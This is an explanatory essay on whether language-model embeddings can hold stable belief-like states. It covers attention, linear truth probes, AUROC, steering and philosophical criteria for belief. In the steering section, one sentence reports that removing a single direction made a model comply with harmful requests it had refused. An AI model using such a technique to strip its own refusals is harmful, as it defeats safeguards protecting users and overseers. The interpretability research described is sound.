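# Can the embeddings of language models hold stable belief-like states?

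## Embeddings, context and probes

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Inside the model, each piece of text is represented by a long list of numbers that depends on the words before it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any such list could hold something like a belief. A belief-like state here means an internal state that tracks whether something is true and guides what the model does, whether or not the model is conscious.

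Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently. One proposed remedy, which Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, is to read a model's beliefs directly from its internal state. Sceptics answer that this state has too many dimensions, is too opaque and changes too much with context for anyone to do so reliably. Judging the dispute requires knowing how a model computes this state and how researchers read it.

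### From text to prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, the units in which it reads and writes. The sentence "The earth is round" becomes four tokens, one for each word. Longer or rarer words are split into pieces. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) gives the example of "corkscrew", which the model Llama-3.1-8B splits into "c", "orks" and "crew".

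An embedding is the list of numbers a language model holds for one token at one layer. Papers also call it an activation, a hidden state or a representation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a common choice in research on this subject, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per embedding, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest model in the same family has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per embedding.

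Each token's first embedding comes from a table with a row of 4,096 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The row for "earth" is the same whatever the text. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers, each of which turns a token's current embedding into a new one.

The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the arithmetic. Each layer contains several attention heads (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). For a given token, a head computes an attention weight for that token and each token before it. These weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies these tokens' embeddings by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the given token's embedding. At "round", a head might put 0.7 on "earth", 0.2 on "round" itself and 0.05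 on each of the other two words. Most of what that head adds at "round" would then come from "earth".

The second step is a small neural network that works on each token's embedding separately and adds its result to that embedding. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation of this step as a memory lookup, in which some of the network's numbers detect a pattern in the embedding and others determine what the network adds when the pattern occurs.

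Both steps add to the embedding and neither replaces it. The embedding after any layer therefore equals the first embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formula:

h(after layer ℓ) = h(first) + the sum of all additions in layers 1 to ℓ

Information that an early layer adds to an embedding stays available to later layers unless a later addition cancels it. Llama-3.1-8B computes 132 embeddings for the four tokens of "The earth is round", one per token at the start and one per token after each of the 32 layers, for a total of 540,672 numbers.

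To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last token's embedding from the final layer by another learned matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. After "The earth is round", a full stop or "and" might get a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. To write a longer text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the process.

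### Why the last token matters

Attention draws only on the current word and the words before it. In "The earth is round", the embedding of "round" can therefore contain something about all four words, but the embedding of "The" can't contain anything about "earth".

In the sentences "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", the embeddings of "The", "earth" and "is" are identical at every layer, because the text up to that point is the same. Any difference in how the model represents the truth of the two sentences can appear only at the last word or after it. For this reason, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, read the embedding of the final token. Every statement in their data ends with a full stop, so this token always starts from the same row of the embedding table, and any later differences in its embedding come from the preceding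 words.

The architecture allows the last token's embedding to carry information about the whole sentence, but does not determine which information it carries. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that the model has to move everything relevant to its next prediction into that embedding. Whether this includes the truth of the sentence is an empirical question.

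### The same word in different texts

Older language software gave each word one fixed embedding. In a model with attention, a word's embedding starts out fixed and then changes depending on the words before it. *ICA Lens* (2026) gives the example of a short paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial bank and twice for the edge of a river. In GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, the four initial embeddings are identical, but they differ after a few layers. The "bank" that follows "sitting on the grassy" then has components related to water, place and posture, while the first financial "bank" has components related to money and organisations.

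The words after the fourth "bank", "of earth holding the river in place", tell a human reader that it means the river's edge. But the paragraph mentions counters, accounts and vaults just before "bank", so the embedding at that position still has financial components. An embedding reflects only the text up to its own position, so anyone interpreting it has to ignore the rest of the sentence.

A usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them and disregards their lengths:

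cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u·v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. |u| is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), although one is twice as long as the other. It is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3).

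In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) used measures of this kind to compare many occurrences of the same words in three early models. On average, a single fixed embedding could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's embeddings across contexts. Words such as "the" and "of" were among the most variable, though they have few distinct meanings. Ethayarajh also found that raw similarities can be misleading. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words had a cosine similarity of almost 1, because all the embeddings lay in a narrow cone.

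In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured how far a word's embedding moves when its meaning changes. They placed words like "bank" in two sentences each and computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the word's embeddings. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.48 in early layers, 0.55 in middle layers and 0.48 in late layers. In a control using reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", the distances for the same word were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19. A change of meaning therefore moved the embedding much further than a change of position did.

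They then replaced a word's embedding in one sentence with the same word's embedding from the other, a technique called activation patching. When they did this in late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the embedding came from. The embeddings had moved closer together again by these layers, but the remaining difference almost entirely determined the prediction, so a small angle between two embeddings is not evidence that their difference is unimportant.

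### Embeddings and weights

The "8B" in Llama-3.1-8B refers to the model's 8 billion weights, which include the table of first embeddings and the matrices in the attention heads. They do not include the attention weights that a head computes for a particular text. Training adjusts the model's weights over a vast amount of text to make the actual next token more probable. After training, they stay fixed in ordinary use.

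Embeddings exist only while the model processes a text. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that each new conversation begins with the model in the same state, with no memory of previous prompts. The same weights and text produce the same embeddings, apart from rounding errors. A chatbot's answers vary mostly because it chooses randomly among likely next tokens.

If a model's handling of "The earth is round" reflects knowledge of the planet's shape, and nothing earlier in the text supplied that knowledge, the weights must already contain it in some form. The embedding a researcher reads at the end of the sentence is the result of applying that knowledge to this particular text. The information can therefore last even though the embedding vanishes after use. "Stable" can mean either that the weights persist or that they produce similar embeddings on different occasions.

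### Linear probes

Nobody can look at an embedding's 4,096 numbers and tell whether they represent a true statement. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small separate classifier that estimates some property of a text from its embedding, without access to the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

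The simplest kind is the linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the embedding, w is a list of numbers of the same length, and b is a single number. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The result p, called the readout, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers. Poulis and colleagues vary this slightly by subtracting the average embedding from every h and leaving out b.

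Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Four invented embeddings would give these readouts:

| Statement | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earth is round (true) | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| The earth is flat (false) | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |

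The points where p is exactly 0.5 form a straight line, with the true statements on one side and the false ones on the other. With 4,096 dimensions, the line becomes a flat boundary of 4,095 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points in the direction in which p rises fastest. Researchers call this a truth direction when true and false statements tend to separate along it.

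If adding another sentence in front of "The earth is round" moved its embedding from (2, 1) to (3, 3), the embedding would move further than the distance between "round" and "flat" in the table. But w·h + b would still be 2 and p would still be 0.88, because the movement is parallel to the boundary. A shift half as long in a different direction, from (2, 1) to (1, 1.5), would lower p to 0.38. An experimenter therefore has to measure how much the readout changes with context directly, because the size of the change in the embedding doesn't determine it.

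### Training and testing a probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements that are indisputably true or false and label them accordingly. They run each statement through the language model and record one embedding, always from the same layer and position. An optimisation procedure then adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model's weights do not change. Since every layer has its own embeddings, a study of Llama-3.1-8B may involve 32 probes, one per layer.

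A probe's success on its training statements proves very little, because with 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can generally separate up to 4,097 points into two groups however they are labelled, even at random. Researchers therefore test the probe on statements held out of training. A good result there rules out mere memorisation, but the probe may still have found some other property that coincides with truth in that collection of statements. A harder test uses a different kind of statement, such as sums for a probe trained on statements about cities.

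One measure of performance is accuracy, the share of statements on the correct side of p = 0.5. Another is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher readout than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67, because the true statement at 0.4 and the false one at 0.6 are on the wrong side of 0.5. The AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, because those two statements form the only one of the nine true-false pairs that is in the wrong order.

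An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one, so it separates the two perfectly but with the sign reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the readouts, not on their values. A probe that gives every true statement 0.99 and every false one 0.98 has an AUROC of 1, but reading those values as degrees of belief would imply that the model is nearly certain of the false statements as well as the true ones.

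Poulis and colleagues also use cosine similarity to compare the vectors w of probes they trained on different tasks and at different layers. If two of these vectors point in nearly the same direction, the probes are measuring nearly the same thing.

### Steering

A probe can show that an embedding contains certain information. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, an accurate probe gives no evidence that the model uses that information for its predictions. To find out, one has to change the embedding and watch what happens. The common way of doing so is steering, which adds a vector to the embedding in the middle of the computation:

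h(new) = h + αv

The vector v is the direction of the change, and the number α sets its strength. The remaining layers then process the altered embedding as usual, and the weights stay fixed. Researchers can use the direction w from a probe as v. They can also compute v by subtracting the average embedding of one group of examples from that of a contrasting group, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains.

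In the two-dimensional example, the average of the true statements is (2.5, 1.5) and the average of the false ones is (0.5, 1.5), so v = (2, 0). Adding half of v to the embedding of "The earth is flat" moves it from (0, 1) to (1, 1), where p = 0.5. Adding all of v moves it to (2, 1), the embedding of "The earth is round". The readout rises by arithmetic alone, so we learn about the model only from its output, by checking whether it becomes more likely to answer yes when asked if the earth is flat.

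Steering has had clear effects on other properties. Ferrando and colleagues describe work in which subtracting a "positive sentiment" direction made a model write negative text. They also describe an experiment in which removing a single direction from the output of each model component led the model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies that found steering fragile and highly sensitive to the strength α, and says that one fixed strength often works poorly across varied inputs. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the same vector can also have different effects in different contexts, because the outcome depends on the embedding it is added to and on the computation that follows. Steering may therefore fail because the model does not use the direction, or only because the experimenter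 chose the wrong layer or strength.

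## The argument and its three possible conclusions

The sceptics' case combines facts about embeddings with a requirement that any belief has to meet. In steps, it runs:

1. An embedding has thousands of dimensions, and none of them carries a label.
2. The meaning of these numbers is opaque to us.
3. The numbers change with the context, that is, with all the text that comes before.
4. A belief must be stable and identifiable.
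5. Embeddings therefore do not hold beliefs.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The philosophers and computer scientists discussed below defend parts of it or reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning, but none defends all of it. Levinstein and Herrmann use the claims about dimensions, opacity and context together, but for a different purpose.

### Obstacles to measuring belief

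Levinstein and Herrmann start by supposing that language models do have beliefs, and ask how to measure them. They see four obstacles. One is that a model's own reports are unreliable. It may state falsehoods, and when someone asks what it believes, it probably does not decode its own embeddings to find out. Another is that its behaviour provides little evidence of its beliefs. A person who keeps investing in the stock market evidently expects it to rise, whatever they say, but a language model only produces text. This has become less of an obstacle since 2023. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that models can now use search engines, and that some systems also write code and send e-mails.

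The other two obstacles correspond to the sceptics' premises. Under the heading "Contextuality of LLMs", Levinstein and Herrmann observe that a model can base its response on anything in the prompt, and also on what the prompt leaves out, so no clever wording can reveal what the model "really thinks". They add that economists and psychologists face the same problem when they study people. In experiments by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose differently depending on how the experimenters described the options. Some economists reply that the participants may have treated the description as evidence.

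This passage is about a model's responses, whereas the sceptics' premise is about its embeddings. Both change with context, but a model can give the same answer from two quite different embeddings.

Under "Opaque and Alien Internal Structure", Levinstein and Herrmann write that researchers can inspect every number in a model without learning what the numbers mean, and that calculations with high-dimensional vectors do not obviously resemble human thought. They adapt an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed to look like identical elephants, though their twigs and branches differ inside. In their version, the bushes are models trained on the same language.

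The image of elephant-shaped bushes is a good reason not to infer human-like machinery from human-like text. But it gives no reason to think that a model has nothing inside that functions as a belief, because every bush has some branches that hold up the elephant's trunk.

Levinstein and Herrmann then turned to probes to get around the opacity. The two probing methods they tested failed to generalise, and they concluded that there was still no lie detector for language models. They left open whether models have beliefs, calling this "largely an empirical matter". In the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, they discussed this question before turning to measurement, and added that if a model tracks truth in a way that guides its actions, it makes sense to call this belief.

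### Three conclusions

The claim that embeddings do not hold beliefs could mean any of three things. Each requires different premises, plus an assumption missing from the list above.

| Conclusion | Premises it uses | Missing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no belief-like states | Embeddings change with context; a belief must be stable | When an embedding changes, nothing relevant in it stays the same, and the weights hold no beliefs either |
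| It has belief-like states, but nobody can decode them reliably | Embeddings have thousands of unlabelled dimensions; their meaning is opaque; they change with context | No method of decoding can overcome these difficulties |
| People can decode these states, but only within narrow conditions | Embeddings change with context | Outside those conditions, the change also makes the readout wrong |

### No belief-like states

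An embedding can change as a whole while one property of it stays fixed, just as a ship sailing due east changes its longitude but keeps its latitude. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an added sentence moved an embedding without changing the probe's readout. Experiments are needed to tell whether the embeddings of real models behave this way, because an embedding can change whether or not such a property stays fixed.

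The word "stable" is also ambiguous. If it means the same list of numbers on every occasion, embeddings are not stable, but presumably neither is the brain activity of a person who thinks about the shape of the earth on two different days. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition from formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. A belief is stable if it persists when the believer also considers other propositions that they do not reject. The paper measures this by degree. If a model still believes that the earth is round alongside 90 out of 100 such propositions, the belief has a stability of 0.9. A belief could have a high score even if every added proposition changed the embedding.

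The argument therefore depends on using "stable" in two senses. Embeddings are clearly unstable in that their numbers change, but it is hard to see why a belief would need that kind of stability. A belief more plausibly has to persist when other considerations are raised, but changing numbers do not show that a model's judgements fail to do so.

Belief-like states do not have to be perfectly stable. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) warns that strict definitions exclude many beliefs that real people hold, and treats logical consistency and sensitivity to new information as matters of degree. A blog post, *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), describes a speaker's reply to the objection that models may not have beliefs as people do. The speaker said that people's reported beliefs depend on how researchers elicit them, and do not always explain their decisions. If people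 still count as having beliefs, some instability is not enough to show that a model has none.

"Identifiable" also has two meanings. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a Bronze Age script from Crete, but few scholars doubt that its tablets record something. Embeddings are opaque, so we cannot identify a belief by looking at the numbers. To conclude that there is no belief, we would have to assume that a state must be legible to us to exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* explains that older arguments about neural networks relied on a related but stronger requirement, that beliefs be "functionally discrete" states.

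A model's weights might hold something stable even if its embeddings do not. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating language-model agents as normal agents, stresses that a model will not recall earlier commitments unless the user supplies them again. This is a good reason to doubt that a model remembers what it agreed to yesterday, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has lasting information about the shape of the earth.

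Some writers deny that models have beliefs, but for other reasons. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, quotes a post in which the reasons given are that models change their answers and have no "stable 'opinion'". Unstable answers matter more than unstable embeddings, because a belief-like state has to guide what the model does. But they are evidence about behaviour, and newer models give more stable answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well an inferred belief predicts a model's outputs. They found that predictability generally rises with capability, and that highly capable models "are usefully described as holding beliefs".

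In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that models have the implicit beliefs and intentions that would give their words meaning. They argue this partly from the opposite premise, that a word's vector stays the same across contexts, so "bat" receives the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. As the example of "bank" showed, this is true only of a token's first embedding. If it were also true of later layers, the premise that embeddings change with context would be false.

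### States that nobody can decode

The claim that belief-like states exist but are unreadable could be true even if those states are unstable. It still needs some evidence that the states exist, and since nobody can read them, that evidence has to come from elsewhere, most likely from behaviour.

Friedman and Duede come closest to defending it, though they take no position on whether models have beliefs and report no consensus on the question. They argue that current probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. On this account, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is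 at stake. One can test which of the two a person has by changing the evidence and the stakes and observing how the person responds. A probe that has learned only to separate true statements from false ones might respond to both.

Here the sceptics have a respectable source for requiring stability. But Friedman and Duede also discuss theories of fragmented belief, in which a person may hold different beliefs in different contexts. If one of these theories is right, variation across contexts doesn't rule out belief, and an observer needs to look at many contexts to find out what someone believes.

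This objection does not depend on the number of dimensions. A probe would face the same difficulty with a two-number embedding if belief and acceptance both moved it in the same direction. The objection also applies only to existing techniques. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself, which leaves open that someone could succeed. They recommend studying behaviour across many kinds of conversation and using probes as a supplement. The objection supports the claim that nobody can yet decode beliefs reliably from embeddings alone, but not that nobody ever could.

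### Decoding within narrow conditions

The most modest conclusion is that a probe can work, but only for certain topics, wordings or kinds of conversation. It does not depend on what a belief must be.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests one reason to expect such limits. A model trains on text by many people with conflicting beliefs, so it does not start out committed to any one set of beliefs. As the context grows, the model narrows down the beliefs of a hypothetical author. This author believes that the earth is round if the context is several paragraphs from a geography textbook, but may not if it is several paragraphs from a flat-earth pamphlet. A probe that works on textbook sentences could then give a different readout after the pamphlet, either because the model's own judgement has changed or because the probe has picked up the hypothetical author's judgement.

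This conclusion is the easiest to test, by applying a probe under conditions it wasn't trained on. If the probe failed, that would show that it is limited, though a better one might still succeed. If it succeeded across very different conditions, that would count against both the conclusion and the claim that nobody can decode such states.

### The objection from next-word prediction

A better-known objection to the idea that language models have beliefs is based on what the models do. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that it produces text without a model of the world or any intention to communicate.

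Shanahan (2022) developed the point with examples in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first answer is a fact about the world, the second a fact about a novel and the third part of a rhyme, but in all three cases the model is producing likely words. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is therefore not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan wrote that a model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but that its internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.

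Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this infers how a system works from what it is for. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about the companies she invests in, because she needs those beliefs to make a profit. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about evolution, which favours reproduction but has produced creatures that track the truth in some areas. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. For example, a model completing "The train left at 9:40 and the journey took 35 minutes, so it arrived at" will predict the next words better if it works out the arrival time than if it relies on which times are common in print.

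The reply defeats the claim that a next-word predictor cannot track truth, but it does not show that any model does. Knowing what is true helps little in predicting Frodo's movements or the next sentence of a flat-earth pamphlet. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that some environments put little pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs and that others favour having no beliefs at all, so they consider the question largely empirical. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the inference that a model fails to represent the world because it was trained on prediction.

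Shanahan's further reason for doubt was that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that models change during training, and that even with fixed weights they can learn temporarily from the prompt. But they concede they have not shown that language models predict text using anything like a model of the world. To find out, they propose studying the hidden quantities that a language model estimates. Someone who predicts coin tosses may estimate the coin's bias, which they never observe directly, and a language model may do something similar with facts about the world.

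*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument that would apply even if it does. The job of a model's internal states is to model the training data, so they are correct to the extent that they do this well. If a simple but inaccurate picture of the world predicted the text best, it would not be defective by that standard, whereas a false belief is defective because it is false. The argument's conclusion is that these states are not beliefs. The comparison with evolution is awkward for this view too. If the process that shapes a state sets its standard of correctness, human beliefs would be correct when they promote reproduction, and few people would accept that.

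In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that the claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and rejected the reading that models are "just" next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. Shanahan thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures that can go and look whether a pot is full of water, and change what they do and say accordingly. It can be used with fewer caveats as systems become able to process images, use tools and control a body.

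The objection from prediction does not depend on embeddings. It would also apply to a next-word predictor that kept its state in three labelled numbers that never varied with context. Similarly, the argument from embeddings would apply to a system trained only to steer a robot, if that system had thousands of opaque, context-sensitive numbers. Answering one argument therefore does not answer the other. If tracking truth helps prediction, researchers have a reason to look for it in the embeddings, but they may not be able to read it there.

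## What would count as a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, which is a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and helps determine what a language model writes. They set four conditions for treating such a representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These conditions come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

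The conditions are meant to pick out representations that function as beliefs inside the model and are useful to the people who study it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might contain something that functions as a belief but is hard to measure. They would not count it as a representation that can "fruitfully play the role of belief". Their account therefore gives some weight to the sceptics' demand that a belief be identifiable.

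### Accuracy

A representation is accurate if its readouts are mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It would meet this standard if a probe gave high values to "Paris is the capital of France", low values to "Penguins can fly", and similarly sensible values to a long list of other familiar claims, but not if the probe did no better than chance on that list. A surprising readout for "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" would not count against the representation's accuracy, because experts disagree about whether that claim is true.

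If the readouts are meant as degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, their values matter as well as their order. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (t₁ − c₁)² + … + (tₙ − cₙ)²

Here c is the credence in a statement, and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For one true and one false statement, credences of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The credences of 0.99 and 0.98 from the earlier AUROC example score 0.96.

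Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, since a model that has read only carefully chosen falsehoods might reasonably believe them. They decided against it, partly because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. They also want beliefs to explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do this better than reasonable ones. The condition resembles the principle of charity, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis defended in different versions. In Davidson's version, someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language must first assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true.

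### Coherence

A representation is coherent if its readouts are consistent with each other. The table gives invented readouts from two representations, one coherent and one not.

| Sentence | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Paris is not in France | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Proust was French | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Paris is in France and Proust was French | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Proust was French and Paris is in France | 0.78 | 0.40 |

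In the middle column, the credences in a claim and its negation add to 1, a combined claim is no more probable than either of its parts, and the order of the parts makes no difference. The credences in the right-hand column break all three rules. Herrmann and Levinstein also require a representation to be "rich", meaning that if it works for two sentences separately, it has to work for their logical combinations.

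The condition also requires the readout to stay roughly the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same readout because they describe the same arrangement. The condition therefore requires a kind of stability, but only in the readout.

*Are language models rational?* describes a proof by the philosopher James Joyce that connects coherence to accuracy. He showed that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and have a lower, and so better, Brier score whatever the facts are. For example, credences of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever is true, while credences of 0.5 in each score 0.50.

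Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Because the test doesn't check the facts, a representation of what is true in a consistent novel could pass as easily as one of what is true in the real world, so coherence is not enough by itself.

### Uniformity

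A representation is uniform if the same decoding method works across subjects. For example, a single direction might separate true statements from false ones about cities, numbers and plants. A direction that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would not be uniform. Neither would one that worked for both but with the sign reversed for cities, because one would have to know the subject to interpret the readout. Uniformity matters because researchers want to apply probes to questions whose answers they do not already know.

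Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a "pragmatic" requirement. They say a model that tracked truth in different ways for different kinds of statement would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. How uniform a representation looks also depends on the tools available. Suppose a probe could read the truth of simple sentences at layer 12, but the truth of sentences joined by "and" only at layer 18, because the model had to evaluate the parts first. A method that always used layer 12 would fail on the joined sentences, but one that chose the layer according to sentence structure could work on both, and the same model's representation would then look uniform.

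This weakens the argument from opacity. If nobody can decode a model's states today, the model fails the condition relative to today's methods but may pass once they improve. Herrmann and Levinstein cited weak evidence against uniformity in the models they discussed, but they expected better techniques to make the condition easier to meet.

### Use

The model also has to use the representation as one would use a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. An experimenter pushes the embedding for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it uses the representation. If the readout changes but the model still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, the representation fails this test of use, unless the experimenter intervened at the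 wrong layer or strength.

Whether a model uses a representation is easier to check for grammar than for belief. If someone changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". The effect of a belief, however, depends on the model's other internal states. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things. Nobody has a full account of how a model produces its output, so no single change in output would confirm in every case that the model uses a belief.

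### Stability over time

All four conditions concern a model's beliefs at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to add a condition on how a model's beliefs at different times should relate to each other. Philosophers disagree more about such rules than about rules for beliefs at a single time, and researchers at the time had made little progress in tracking how a model's beliefs change.

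Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to deny that a model has beliefs just because those beliefs shift during training. But within a single conversation, where any change comes from the text, they think it may be reasonable to require some stability. Citing the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, they suggest that new information should not usually make a model drop certain beliefs.

Even a stable believer may change its mind. The standard Bayesian rule for doing so, called conditionalisation, is:

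P₁ = P₀(· | E)

P₀ is the believer's credences before learning something, P₁ is its credences afterwards, and E is everything it learns. For any proposition A, the new credence P₁(A) should equal the old credence in A given E, which is P₀(A and E) / P₀(E).

Suppose that Tom is 90% confident that a museum opens on Mondays. He thinks there is a 2% chance of seeing a "Closed on Mondays" sign on its door if it does open then, and an 80% chance if it does not. When he sees the sign, his credence should become:

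P₁(open) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.018 / 0.098 ≈ 0.18

Tom has changed his mind, but not his view of what the sign would mean. If he had learned only that the door was green, and thought this equally likely either way, his credence should have stayed at 0.9. A drop to 0.18 because of the door's colour would suggest that his belief was unstable. A change in a readout after someone adds text to a prompt is therefore ambiguous. Before counting it as instability, an experimenter has to ask whether the new text was evidence about the question.

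*Are language models rational?*, by Hofweber and colleagues, questions whether conditionalisation applies to current models. It says that it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception, and it treats fine-tuning and direct editing as changes that people impose on a model from outside. Herrmann and Levinstein are more willing to treat a prompt as a source of information. Their view seems more natural for a model that can look up a museum's opening hours during a conversation, since what it finds is very much like evidence.

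### Belief without an inner representation

The four conditions assume there is a representation to find. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief do not require one. They look inside models because researchers have complete access to the embeddings and weights, but much less evidence from behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the main elements of the representational approach, which holds that a believer typically has an inner representation of what they believe. Other accounts define belief by what the believer does or would do.

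*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. A person with this belief tends to say so when asked, to look in the fridge when they want a beer, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty. On this account, having the belief is just having enough of these dispositions. Some exceptions don't count against having the belief. For example, someone who keeps quiet about their beer because they are stingy still believes it is there.

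*Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* treats internal structure as relevant to belief only because it causes the believer's dispositions. Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion. Extraverts' brains make them outgoing, but they count as extraverts because they are outgoing, so an alien with a completely different brain could be one too. Schwitzgebel also thinks that a system with no conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer, and the paper introduces the term "belief*" for such systems. A model might have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently said so when asked and frequently said so when the fact was relevant to something else. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly defends attributing beliefs to language models in a "metaphysically undemanding" sense, but urges greater caution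 about consciousness.

If Schwitzgebel is right, the argument from embeddings fails whatever experiments with probes may find. Thousands of opaque, shifting numbers wouldn't rule out belief* as long as they produced the right pattern of answers. But a successful probe wouldn't settle whether a model has a belief. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* argues that people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal, but tend to act as if they were not, neither quite have that belief nor quite lack it. A probe could read a model's judgement perfectly at the end of one sentence and still miss a similar gap between that judgement and what the model does elsewhere.

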